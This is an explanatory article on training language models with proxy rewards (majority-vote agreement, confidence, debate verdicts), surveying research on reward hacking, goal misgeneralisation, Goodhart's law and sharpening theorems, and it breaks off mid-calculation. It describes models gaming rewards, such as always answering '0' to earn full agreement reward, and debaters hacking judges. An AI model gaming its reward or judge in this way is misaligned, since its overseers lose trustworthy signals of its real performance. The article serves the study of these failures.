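# When agents trained to agree or to win debates stop tracking the truth

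## Agreement, confidence and verdicts as stand-ins for correctness

A language model generates text with some randomness, so it can give different answers when someone asks it the same question several times. Some training methods use this fact to do without an answer key. The model attempts a mathematics problem, say, 32 times. A program finds the most common final answer, and every attempt that ended in that answer earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a method on this rule and also pointed out its weakness: one optimal strategy under such a reward is to give the same answer to every question. A model that writes "0" whatever the problem agrees with itself 32 times out of 32 and collects the full reward without solving anything. (One of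 their own training runs ended in roughly this way.)

The designers of such a model want correct answers, which are the *goal*, but they reward agreement, which is a *proxy*, a measurable signal that training optimises in place of the goal. In most experiments on this subject, the researchers have the *ground truth*, meaning trusted correct answers, but they keep it out of training and use it only to measure accuracy along the way. Shafayat and colleagues, for instance, tested their models on three sets of competition problems whose answers played no part in the reward. Without such a check, researchers can't tell from the reward curve whether the model is getting better at mathematics or only giving the same answer more often. *Decoupling* is the point in training after which the proxy keeps rising and the goal no longer does.

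In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a rule scores each one, and an update adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. This often repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose the rule gives 1 to each attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest, and 20 of 32 attempts at a problem answer 17. The average reward is 20/32, or 0.625, so each attempt that answered 17 is 0.375 above average and each of the others is 0.625 below it. The update makes 17 more likely, and the calculation is the same whether or not 17 is correct. Once all 32 attempts agree, they all have the average score, and the reward on that problem stops changing the model.

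### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a signal that correlates with the true objective under some baseline way of behaving. In one of the paper's examples, traffic control, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars move as they normally do under human drivers. The paper defines *reward hacking* as what happens when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and produces a worse result on the true objective than the baseline did.

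*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed a stricter test, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviors in the opposite order from the goal. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally, but the reward counts only the attic, so cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Agreement fails this test because it scores a model that always writes "0" above one that is right four times out of five. Failing the test shows that a proxy can be hacked, but not whether training will lead a model to hack it.

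Both definitions are among the attempts to formalise Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. For experiments, it is often more practical to define reward hacking loosely, as raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. If accuracy during a run climbs from 30% to 60% and then falls to 45% while the reward keeps rising, the proxy no longer tracks the goal. But the model is still more accurate than when it started, so the run does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the starting model is the baseline.

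In all of these cases the reward itself is faulty, but a system can also end up pursuing the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it could succeed by following a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent kept following it even as negative rewards accumulated. The agent had never been rewarded for following itself, which had led to success only because the original partner was reliable.

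One way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation is to check the reward during the bad behaviour. A reward-hacking model scores well while it misbehaves, whereas the agent among the spheres scored badly. The remedy for reward hacking is a better reward or less optimisation of the existing one, while the remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training situations, such as some with unreliable partners. Usage is not settled, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. Shah and colleagues' narrower usage is more helpful here, because an agent can learn to go along with others under either failure, but the reward is at fault only in reward hacking.

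### Three set-ups and their proxies

The simplest arrangement rewards a single model for agreeing with its own samples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this on the same questions later used to test the model, without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a vote over their final answers sets a provisional label. The model then trains on 32 of those responses, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 otherwise. The proxy for correctness is the share of responses that match. The label changes as the model does, because each new vote comes from the updated model.

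A *confidence reward* is higher when the model assigns higher probability to its own output. It needs no vote, but it measures much the same thing as one. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, about 70% of a large batch of samples will contain that answer, so counting votes is a way of estimating the model's confidence.

In the second set-up, several models discuss a question and revise their answers, but nobody trains them on the exchange. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which each copy of a model answers alone, then sees the other copies' answers and is asked to update its own, usually over two rounds. In one example, a word problem about gems in a treasure chest, one agent first answers 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other agent's solution, the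 first agent changes its answer to 560, and after another exchange to 595. The proxy for correctness is the agents' shared final answer. No reward pushes them towards agreement, but the instruction to revise in light of other answers may, and users are likely to take unanimity as a sign that the answer is correct. A *wrong consensus* occurs when all the agents settle on an incorrect answer.

Du and colleagues call their procedure debate, but their agents have no assigned sides and nothing to win. *Debate training*, the third set-up, is adversarial. Two models defend opposing answers, a judge (a person or another model) reads the arguments and picks a winner, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent has an incentive to expose its flaws, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can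 still pick the right side. The judge's verdict is the proxy for correctness. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots and biases. A debater that exploits them to win is *judge hacking*.

The third proxy is also harder to interpret than the other two. One debater's win is the other's loss, so when a model debates a copy of itself, the average reward cannot rise, however persuasive both copies become. Measuring progress on this proxy requires an outside standard, such as the win rate against an earlier version of the model.

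### Why agreement carries information about correctness

Agreement was used to choose answers before it was used as a reward. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many worked solutions from a model and kept the most common final answer, with no further training. This is called *majority voting*, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, not more than half. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, while faulty ones are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer.

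The classical argument for trusting majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which applies to votes between two options of which one is correct. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such voters the figure is 75.3%, and with 101 about 98%. But if each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further.

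The theorem rests on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. *Competence* requires each voter to be right more than half the time. *Independence* requires that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is right. Voters who never communicate can still violate independence if they share evidence, a language or a method, because whatever misleads one will tend to mislead the rest.

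The competence assumption is weaker for questions with many possible answers, because the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose correct answer still comes first in the vote because its wrong answers scatter widely. If a tempting misreading of the problem instead leads 35% of the samples to the same wrong answer, a large enough vote will almost always choose that answer.

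Repeated samples from one model can't easily satisfy both assumptions at once. On any given question the samples are independent, since each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, but the model's competence varies from question to question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the yes-or-no questions in a test and 30% of the time on the other half. A single attempt is right 60% of the time on average, as in Condorcet's favourable case. But a majority vote of three samples is right on 97.2% of the easier questions and 21.6% of the harder ones, an average of 59.4%, which is slightly worse than not voting. As more votes are added, the average falls towards 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tension among human voters: their votes are plausibly independent once their shared circumstances are held fixed, but some of those circumstances will mislead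 most voters into the wrong answer.

More samples therefore help only up to a point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error of a majority vote into two parts. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The other arises where the model's most common answer is wrong, and is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) starts from the same limit, that a vote on one question only returns the model's most common answer and cannot add information about whether it is correct. But it argues that this limit does not carry over to training on many questions, because the errors on separate questions can cancel out.

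Discussion weakens independence more directly. If two of Condorcet's three voters copy the first, the vote is always unanimous, but the majority's accuracy falls from 64.8% to 60%. Discussion can also raise competence if the agents find real mistakes in one another's work. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

Condorcet's theorem concerns voters whose abilities are fixed before the vote, but rewarding agreement changes the voters. They can come to agree more often by becoming more alike or by becoming more accurate. Evidence that agreement predicted correctness before training is a reason to try rewarding it, but much weaker evidence that agreement will still predict correctness after a thousand updates.

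### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical results show what can go wrong, or what must go wrong under certain assumptions. Skalse and colleagues, for example, assume nothing about how training proceeds and ask only whether some improvement on the proxy could make the outcome worse on the true goal. Only training runs can show how often this happens in practice. By rewarding agreement and keeping the answer key hidden, researchers can find when agreement stops tracking correctness. With a parallel run that rewards correct answers, they can separate the effect of the proxy from the effect of training itself. The findings apply most directly to the models, question sets and training lengths tested. Many of the questions are mathematical because a program can check the answers.

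Studies of prompted discussion do not change the models, so researchers can isolate the effect of the discussion by comparing answers before and after it, or by comparing its results with a plain vote among the same number of agents. These studies cannot show what would happen if the agents were then rewarded for agreeing. In trained debates, a researcher who knows the correct answers can check whether debaters that win more often also lead the judge to the truth more often, but the result may not hold for a different judge.

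Cooperative games, in which several agents share one score, provide an exact measure of success and make it easy to bring in an unfamiliar partner, but they are very different from language models answering questions. Deployed systems have real stakes and scale, but there is seldom an answer key, and several things tend to change at once. Studying them can show that a proxy has diverged from its goal, but usually reveals much less about why.

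## Mathematical results on optimising a proxy

Goodhart's law is a general observation about measures, and a designer can't use it to predict when a particular proxy will fail or how badly. Researchers have tried to work this out mathematically, mostly by defining a goal and a proxy and deriving what happens to the goal as the proxy rises.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with a goal.

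*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selection alone. Suppose a judge scores 100 arguments, and each score reflects the argument's quality plus some luck. The top-scoring argument is probably both good and lucky, so its quality tends to be lower than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure. By itself, it only makes the proxy overstate the goal, and the top-scoring argument may still be the best choice.

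In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. For agreement, researchers might find that answers with 80% of the votes are correct more often than answers with 50%. A model that gives the same answer every time, to every question, is far outside the range they checked. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

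*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. People who work separately often agree because each has found the correct answer. If they copy one another, they agree just as much, whether or not the answer is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example closer to verdicts. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so an automated judge may learn to favour length. Optimising against that judge then produces longer answers that are no better.

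*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, as when a debater hacks the judge. When the designer's own incentive creates the problem, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward.

The forms often occur together. For instance, a debater might win by moving the argument to a subject the judge knows nothing about, which is both adversarial and extremal.

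### Proxy equals goal plus error

In a simple model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals an output's goal value plus an error. Suppose the goal values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An output with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected goal value of 2 and an expected error of 2, because both have the same spread, so the proxy overstates the expected goal value by a factor of two. But an output with a proxy value of 6 has an expected goal value of 3, so choosing outputs with higher proxy values still helps, however far the selection goes.

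This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the errors follow one such distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that the standard deviation is still 1. The correlation between proxy and goal is still about 0.71, but a proxy value of 4 now implies an expected goal value of about 1.3, a proxy value of 10 implies about 0.4, and a proxy value of 20 implies about 0.2. The expected goal value falls because an extreme proxy value most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary output.

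In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the average goal value of outputs above the threshold then returns to the average for all outputs, so extreme selection provides no benefit over not selecting at all. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value instead grows without bound.

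El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same additive model but ask how well the proxy and the goal correlate among only the top-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. When the errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), the correlation becomes negative, so a higher score among the top candidates predicts a worse result.

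This happens because power-law errors that exceed a threshold tend to exceed it by more when the threshold is higher. Suppose errors above any given size average one and a half times that size, and we select every candidate with a proxy value of at least 10. A candidate with a goal value of 0 passes only if its error is at least 10. Such errors average 15, so its expected proxy value after passing is 15. A candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9 or more. Those errors average 13.5, so its expected proxy value after passing is 14.5. Among the candidates that pass, those with the lower goal value therefore have the higher proxy value on average.

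El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from such cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of candidates may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures don't hold for all distributions. When goal values also follow a power law, selection can be much narrower before it does harm, and if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to extreme ones unless something is also known about the tails.

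Whether the error is independent of the goal value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which goal values follow a standard normal distribution and the error is always zero, except on mediocre outputs (those with goal values between −1 and 1), where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every goal value and has no heavy tail. Yet among outputs with a proxy value above 4, the mediocre ones outnumber those with a goal value above 4 by more than 500 to 1. However high the proxy threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected outputs never exceeds 1, whereas with independent normal errors it would grow without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but has a heavier tail at lower goal values. Selecting on the proxy then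 drives the expected goal value towards minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attempts to formalise the law without assuming independence.

### Why a penalty for change may not help

Developers commonly try to contain reward errors by limiting how far training can change a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model on those predictions. They usually subtract from the predicted rating a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, averaged over the trained model's outputs. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep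 producing outputs that the reward model rates accurately.

Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the original model's chance of producing an output with a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model that produces such outputs once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score about 1.5 higher. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the new model instead produces scores above a million once in a million outputs, the average rises by the same 1.5, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. By producing rarer and more extreme outputs, a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no penalty, and if the extreme scores are errors, its real quality hardly changes.

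With a light tail, this trick fails. If the chance of a score above *t* falls exponentially, as e^(−*t*), then making scores above 1,000 appear once in a thousand outputs raises the average score by about 1 and the KL divergence by about 1 nat. Choosing still rarer outputs does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence, in which case real improvement is still possible. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for text that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that produced the best text from this search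 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and added more than 13 nats of divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rare, extreme scores.

Heavy tails are also an unlikely explanation for failures of agreement rewards. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A reward of 0 or 1 for matching the majority is bounded, as is a verdict of win or lose, and the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero. The remaining danger for these proxies is that their error depends on the goal, as in the example where only mediocre outputs had errors. An agreement reward's errors do fall on particular questions, those where the model's most common answer is wrong.

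### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how performance on the goal rises and falls as a language model optimises a learned reward. They needed a measure of the goal that they could compute for every output, so they used a *gold* reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its scores, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and tracked the gold score.

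They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured the distance *d* from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these formulas to the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)
- reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (α − β × ln *d*)

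α and β come from the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With best-of-n, *d* grows slowly as *n* increases, since the KL divergence is about ln *n* − 1 for large *n*. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of only about 2.4. Larger proxy reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

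These curves describe particular models in 2022, and Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating from them. They didn't expect the curves to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, because they judged the models of the time too weak to do this. They thought more capable models might do so, and that the curves might then break down.

Kwa and colleagues' results also make the curves harder to explain. The open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed error that is independent of the goal should not cause overoptimisation. They think the most likely explanation is that the error is not independent, and that the outputs the proxy overrates tend to be bad in some way. They also mention that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

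Laidlaw and colleagues later used a similar set-up, with a larger reward model as the goal and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered their language model's true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. They also found that a model could hack the larger reward model when they optimised hard enough against it. The "goal" in such experiments is therefore also a proxy, and is reliable only under limited optimisation.

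### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A proxy is *unhackable* under Skalse and colleagues' test, introduced above, if it never ranks two behaviours in the opposite order from the goal. Raising such a proxy by any amount can leave the goal unchanged but can never lower it.

Their cleaning robot, whose owner values three rooms equally, shows how fragile this property is. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The same reward becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the goal, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom on 90% of days scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal. The second behaviour is better for the owner but scores lower on the proxy.

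Skalse and colleagues prove that this is close to unavoidable. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the policies under consideration include all random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the goal does and those that give every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of behaviours, and if two rewards have different directions, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases the other.

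The result also holds for any smaller set of random policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that the smaller set includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not avoid the result, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. By contrast, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal.

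Language models sample their answers at random, so the first case seems closer to them than the second. But a network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so it probably cannot make every small change to its behaviour independently. Its policies would then form an infinite set without an open subset. Skalse and colleagues have no general result for such sets, only one example where a non-trivial simplification of the reward is unhackable and another where it is not.

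The paper also describes its definition as arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some behaviour has a low proxy value and a high goal value, even when training on the proxy would never lead to that behaviour. The example given is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem is still a good reason not to expect a guarantee.

### A geometric account of the turning point

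*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why optimising a proxy often improves the true goal at first and later worsens it. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides and corners. Each corner is a policy with no randomness. A reward is a direction through this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the polytope.

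A two-dimensional example shows how the decline begins. Here *x* measures how carefully an agent works and *y* how uniform its answers are, both between −1 and 1. The proxy is *x* + *y*/2 and the goal is *x* − *y*/2, so more care raises both, while more uniformity raises the proxy but lowers the goal. Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the steepest route up the proxy, which raises *x* twice as fast as *y*. At (1, 0.5), *x* reaches its limit, with the proxy at 1.25 and the goal at 0.75. The proxy can then increase only if *y* does, so training moves along the edge to (1, 1), where the proxy is 1.5 and the goal has fallen to 0.5.

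The goal reward falls because no improvements remain that raise both it and the proxy. The proxy hasn't changed during the run, and its errors haven't grown. If training starts inside the polytope and the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the goal reward must rise at first. Training has to turn each time it meets a boundary, and each turn may take it away from the goal. Such a turn is more likely with more optimisation or a larger angle between the rewards.

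To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended the two to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing force. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This percentage includes declines of any size. It also depends on how the researchers sampled environments and rewards, so it can't be read as the chance that a language model's training will go wrong.

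The geometry gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The designer needs an upper limit on the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the designer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved, and stops training when this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the two-dimensional example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the threshold is about 0.89. The ratio is about 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 along the edge, so the rule stops training at (1, 0.5), where the true reward is highest.

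In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets the limit on the angle too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. Designers who reward agreement or verdicts usually do so because they can get little such evaluation, although a small set of checked answers might be enough for a rough estimate.

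### Correlated proxies and the penalty they suggest

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, given earlier, only requires the proxy to correlate with the goal under a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, which it describes as less strict than Skalse and colleagues', and proves that its corrected reward is not hackable in this sense.

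From the definition, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the goal must improve. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and measure improvements in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

improvement in goal ≥ (improvement in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

where χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the goal must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the limit is −0.25, and the goal may have got worse. The same improvement in the proxy is more trustworthy when the policy has changed less to obtain it.

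This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². RLHF usually penalises KL divergence, which rises more slowly than χ² when the new policy favours behaviour that was rare under the base policy. If the base policy does something 1% of the time and the new policy always does it, the KL divergence is about 4.6 but χ² is 99. The new penalty also compares *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, rather than only the choices made in each state. In long tasks, small differences in each choice can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could make nearly the same choices as the base policy and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a model that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

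In the experiment where the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, it reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, with little difference between them. In the insulin simulation, training with penalties on occupancy measures improved on the base policy, but training with penalties on individual choices did not. The results for both experiments use the best strength of each kind of penalty, and finding that strength requires measuring the true reward. The theory recommends a strength based on *r*, but a designer would also have to estimate *r* from trusted answers.

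### When the agents produce the proxy

All of these results treat the proxy as a fixed function, so the same behaviour gets the same score throughout training. El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closest to a changing proxy by simulating a recommender system that changes its user's preferences, but their proxy is still a fixed function of the system's settings. The proxy, which was used to choose those settings, underestimated how strongly past recommendations would affect the user. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the proxy achieved a goal value of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real systems.

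Rewarding agreement differs from using a fixed reward because the model's own answers determine what earns the reward. A fixed reward might give 1 for the answer 17 and 0 for the answer 23, so a model that gave each half the time would earn 0.5 on average. If the reward is instead 1 when two samples match, always answering 17 or always answering 23 earns 1, but giving each half the time earns only 0.5 on average. Mixing two policies that each earn the maximum reward therefore produces a worse one, which is impossible with a fixed reward. Skalse and colleagues' proof and Karwowski and colleagues' polytope both rely on a mixture of two policies earning the average of their rewards, so neither applies directly to agreement rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues' limit compares the base and trained policies on the same proxy, whereas a majority label can change between the two.

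Debate has a similar complication even if the judge never changes, because whether an argument wins depends on the reply of an opponent that is also being trained.

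## Why rewarding agreement or confidence strengthens existing beliefs

Rewarding a model for agreement or confidence tends to make the answers it already favours more likely, whether or not they are correct. Researchers call this *sharpening*, and much of it follows from the reward formulas.

### What the formulas reward

Let *x* be a question and *y* everything the model writes in response, including its final answer. The majority-vote reward is then

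- majority vote: r(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* ends in the most common final answer among the N samples for *x*, and 0 otherwise.

Confidence rewards look at single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas behind many such methods, including these two:

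- negative token entropy: r(*x*, *y*) = −(1/T) × Σ H(p_t)
- self-certainty: r(*x*, *y*) = (1/T) × Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

T is the number of tokens in *y*, p_t is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible tokens at position t, and Σ sums over all the tokens in *y*. H is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. U gives every token the same probability, so self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal.

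With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 gets a negative-entropy reward of −0.69 and a self-certainty reward of 0. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards rise to −0.33 and 0.51, and at 0.99 and 0.01 they rise to −0.06 and 1.61. Neither formula includes the correct answer. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, so Kwa and colleagues' point that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic heavy-tailed case does not apply to it.

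### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues work out what majority-vote training does to a model on one question. They start from the usual objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. By a standard result, the best model under this objective for a fixed reward r is found by multiplying each output's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the majority-vote reward, the probability of every output that ends in the most common answer is multiplied by e^(1/β), and the others stay the same before rescaling.

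Suppose β is 1 and a model gives its most common answer 40% of the time, so the odds of that answer are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. One complete round of optimisation multiplies the odds by 2.72, which raises the answer's share to 64%. If each further round takes a new vote and starts from the updated model, the share rises to 83%, then 93%, then 97%.

The theorem states that this share converges to 100%. The final model is the original with every output that led to a different answer removed, so it has no new lines of reasoning. For example, if the original reached the answer 17 by one line of reasoning in 30% of samples and by another in 10%, the final model uses the first 75% of the time and the second 25%.

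He and colleagues assume that the most common answer stays the same throughout training and that every update makes progress. The proof requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's best model, because a share that merely rises every time could rise by less and less and stop short of 100%. How fast the share approaches 100% depends on this fraction. If every update reaches the best model, the gap to 100% is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. With β at 1 and updates that cover only 1% of the distance, the gap shrinks by about 0.6% per update.

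To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem began with a share of only 7% to 15%. After 50 steps its share had reached 98.5% to 99.8%, and the winning answer had never changed. Their ordinary training runs used eight samples per vote, which they consider reasonably stable in practice. But an answer with a 10% share is missing from 43% of eight-sample votes, so the first assumption is less secure there.

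The repeated multiplication also depends on comparing the model, in each round, with its own latest version. If the penalty compared it with the original model every time, the share in the example would stop at 64%. The default runs by He and colleagues had no penalty, so β does not correspond to any setting in them. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting the outcome of majority-vote training than how quickly training reaches it.

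The case is weaker for rewards other than majority voting. He and colleagues conclude that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution, but for these others they offer only a proof sketch. The sketch assumes that a more probable output always earns a higher reward, which they say is not true of self-certainty. Token entropy can violate this assumption too. Suppose a model starts with token A 80% of the time and then chooses evenly between two continuations, so each output has a probability of 0.4. The other 20% of the time it starts with B, which has only one possible continuation. The output that starts with B is half as likely as either of the others, but its average entropy is 0.25 instead of 0.60, so it earns a higher reward. Training on token entropy would still make this model more certain, but of an output it was originally less likely to write.

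Zhang, Yao and colleagues (*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, 2025) try to avoid the weakness of voting by looking at the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their reward is higher when a sample's intermediate steps already make its own final answer more likely than the other samples' answers. They found this pattern more often in correct solutions. They also add a separate bonus for less predictable steps. But if every sample ends in the same answer, the consistency part of the reward is at its maximum because there is no other answer to compare it with.

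### One question with two possible answers

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a single-author preprint, calculates the average update exactly for a simple case. A model answers a question "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. Training takes three samples and rewards those that match the majority. It adjusts the *logit* z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and positive when "yes" is more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each rewarded "yes" raises the logit by 1 − p, each rewarded "no" lowers it by p, and the update is the average over the three samples. For p = 0.6, the four possible votes contribute as follows:

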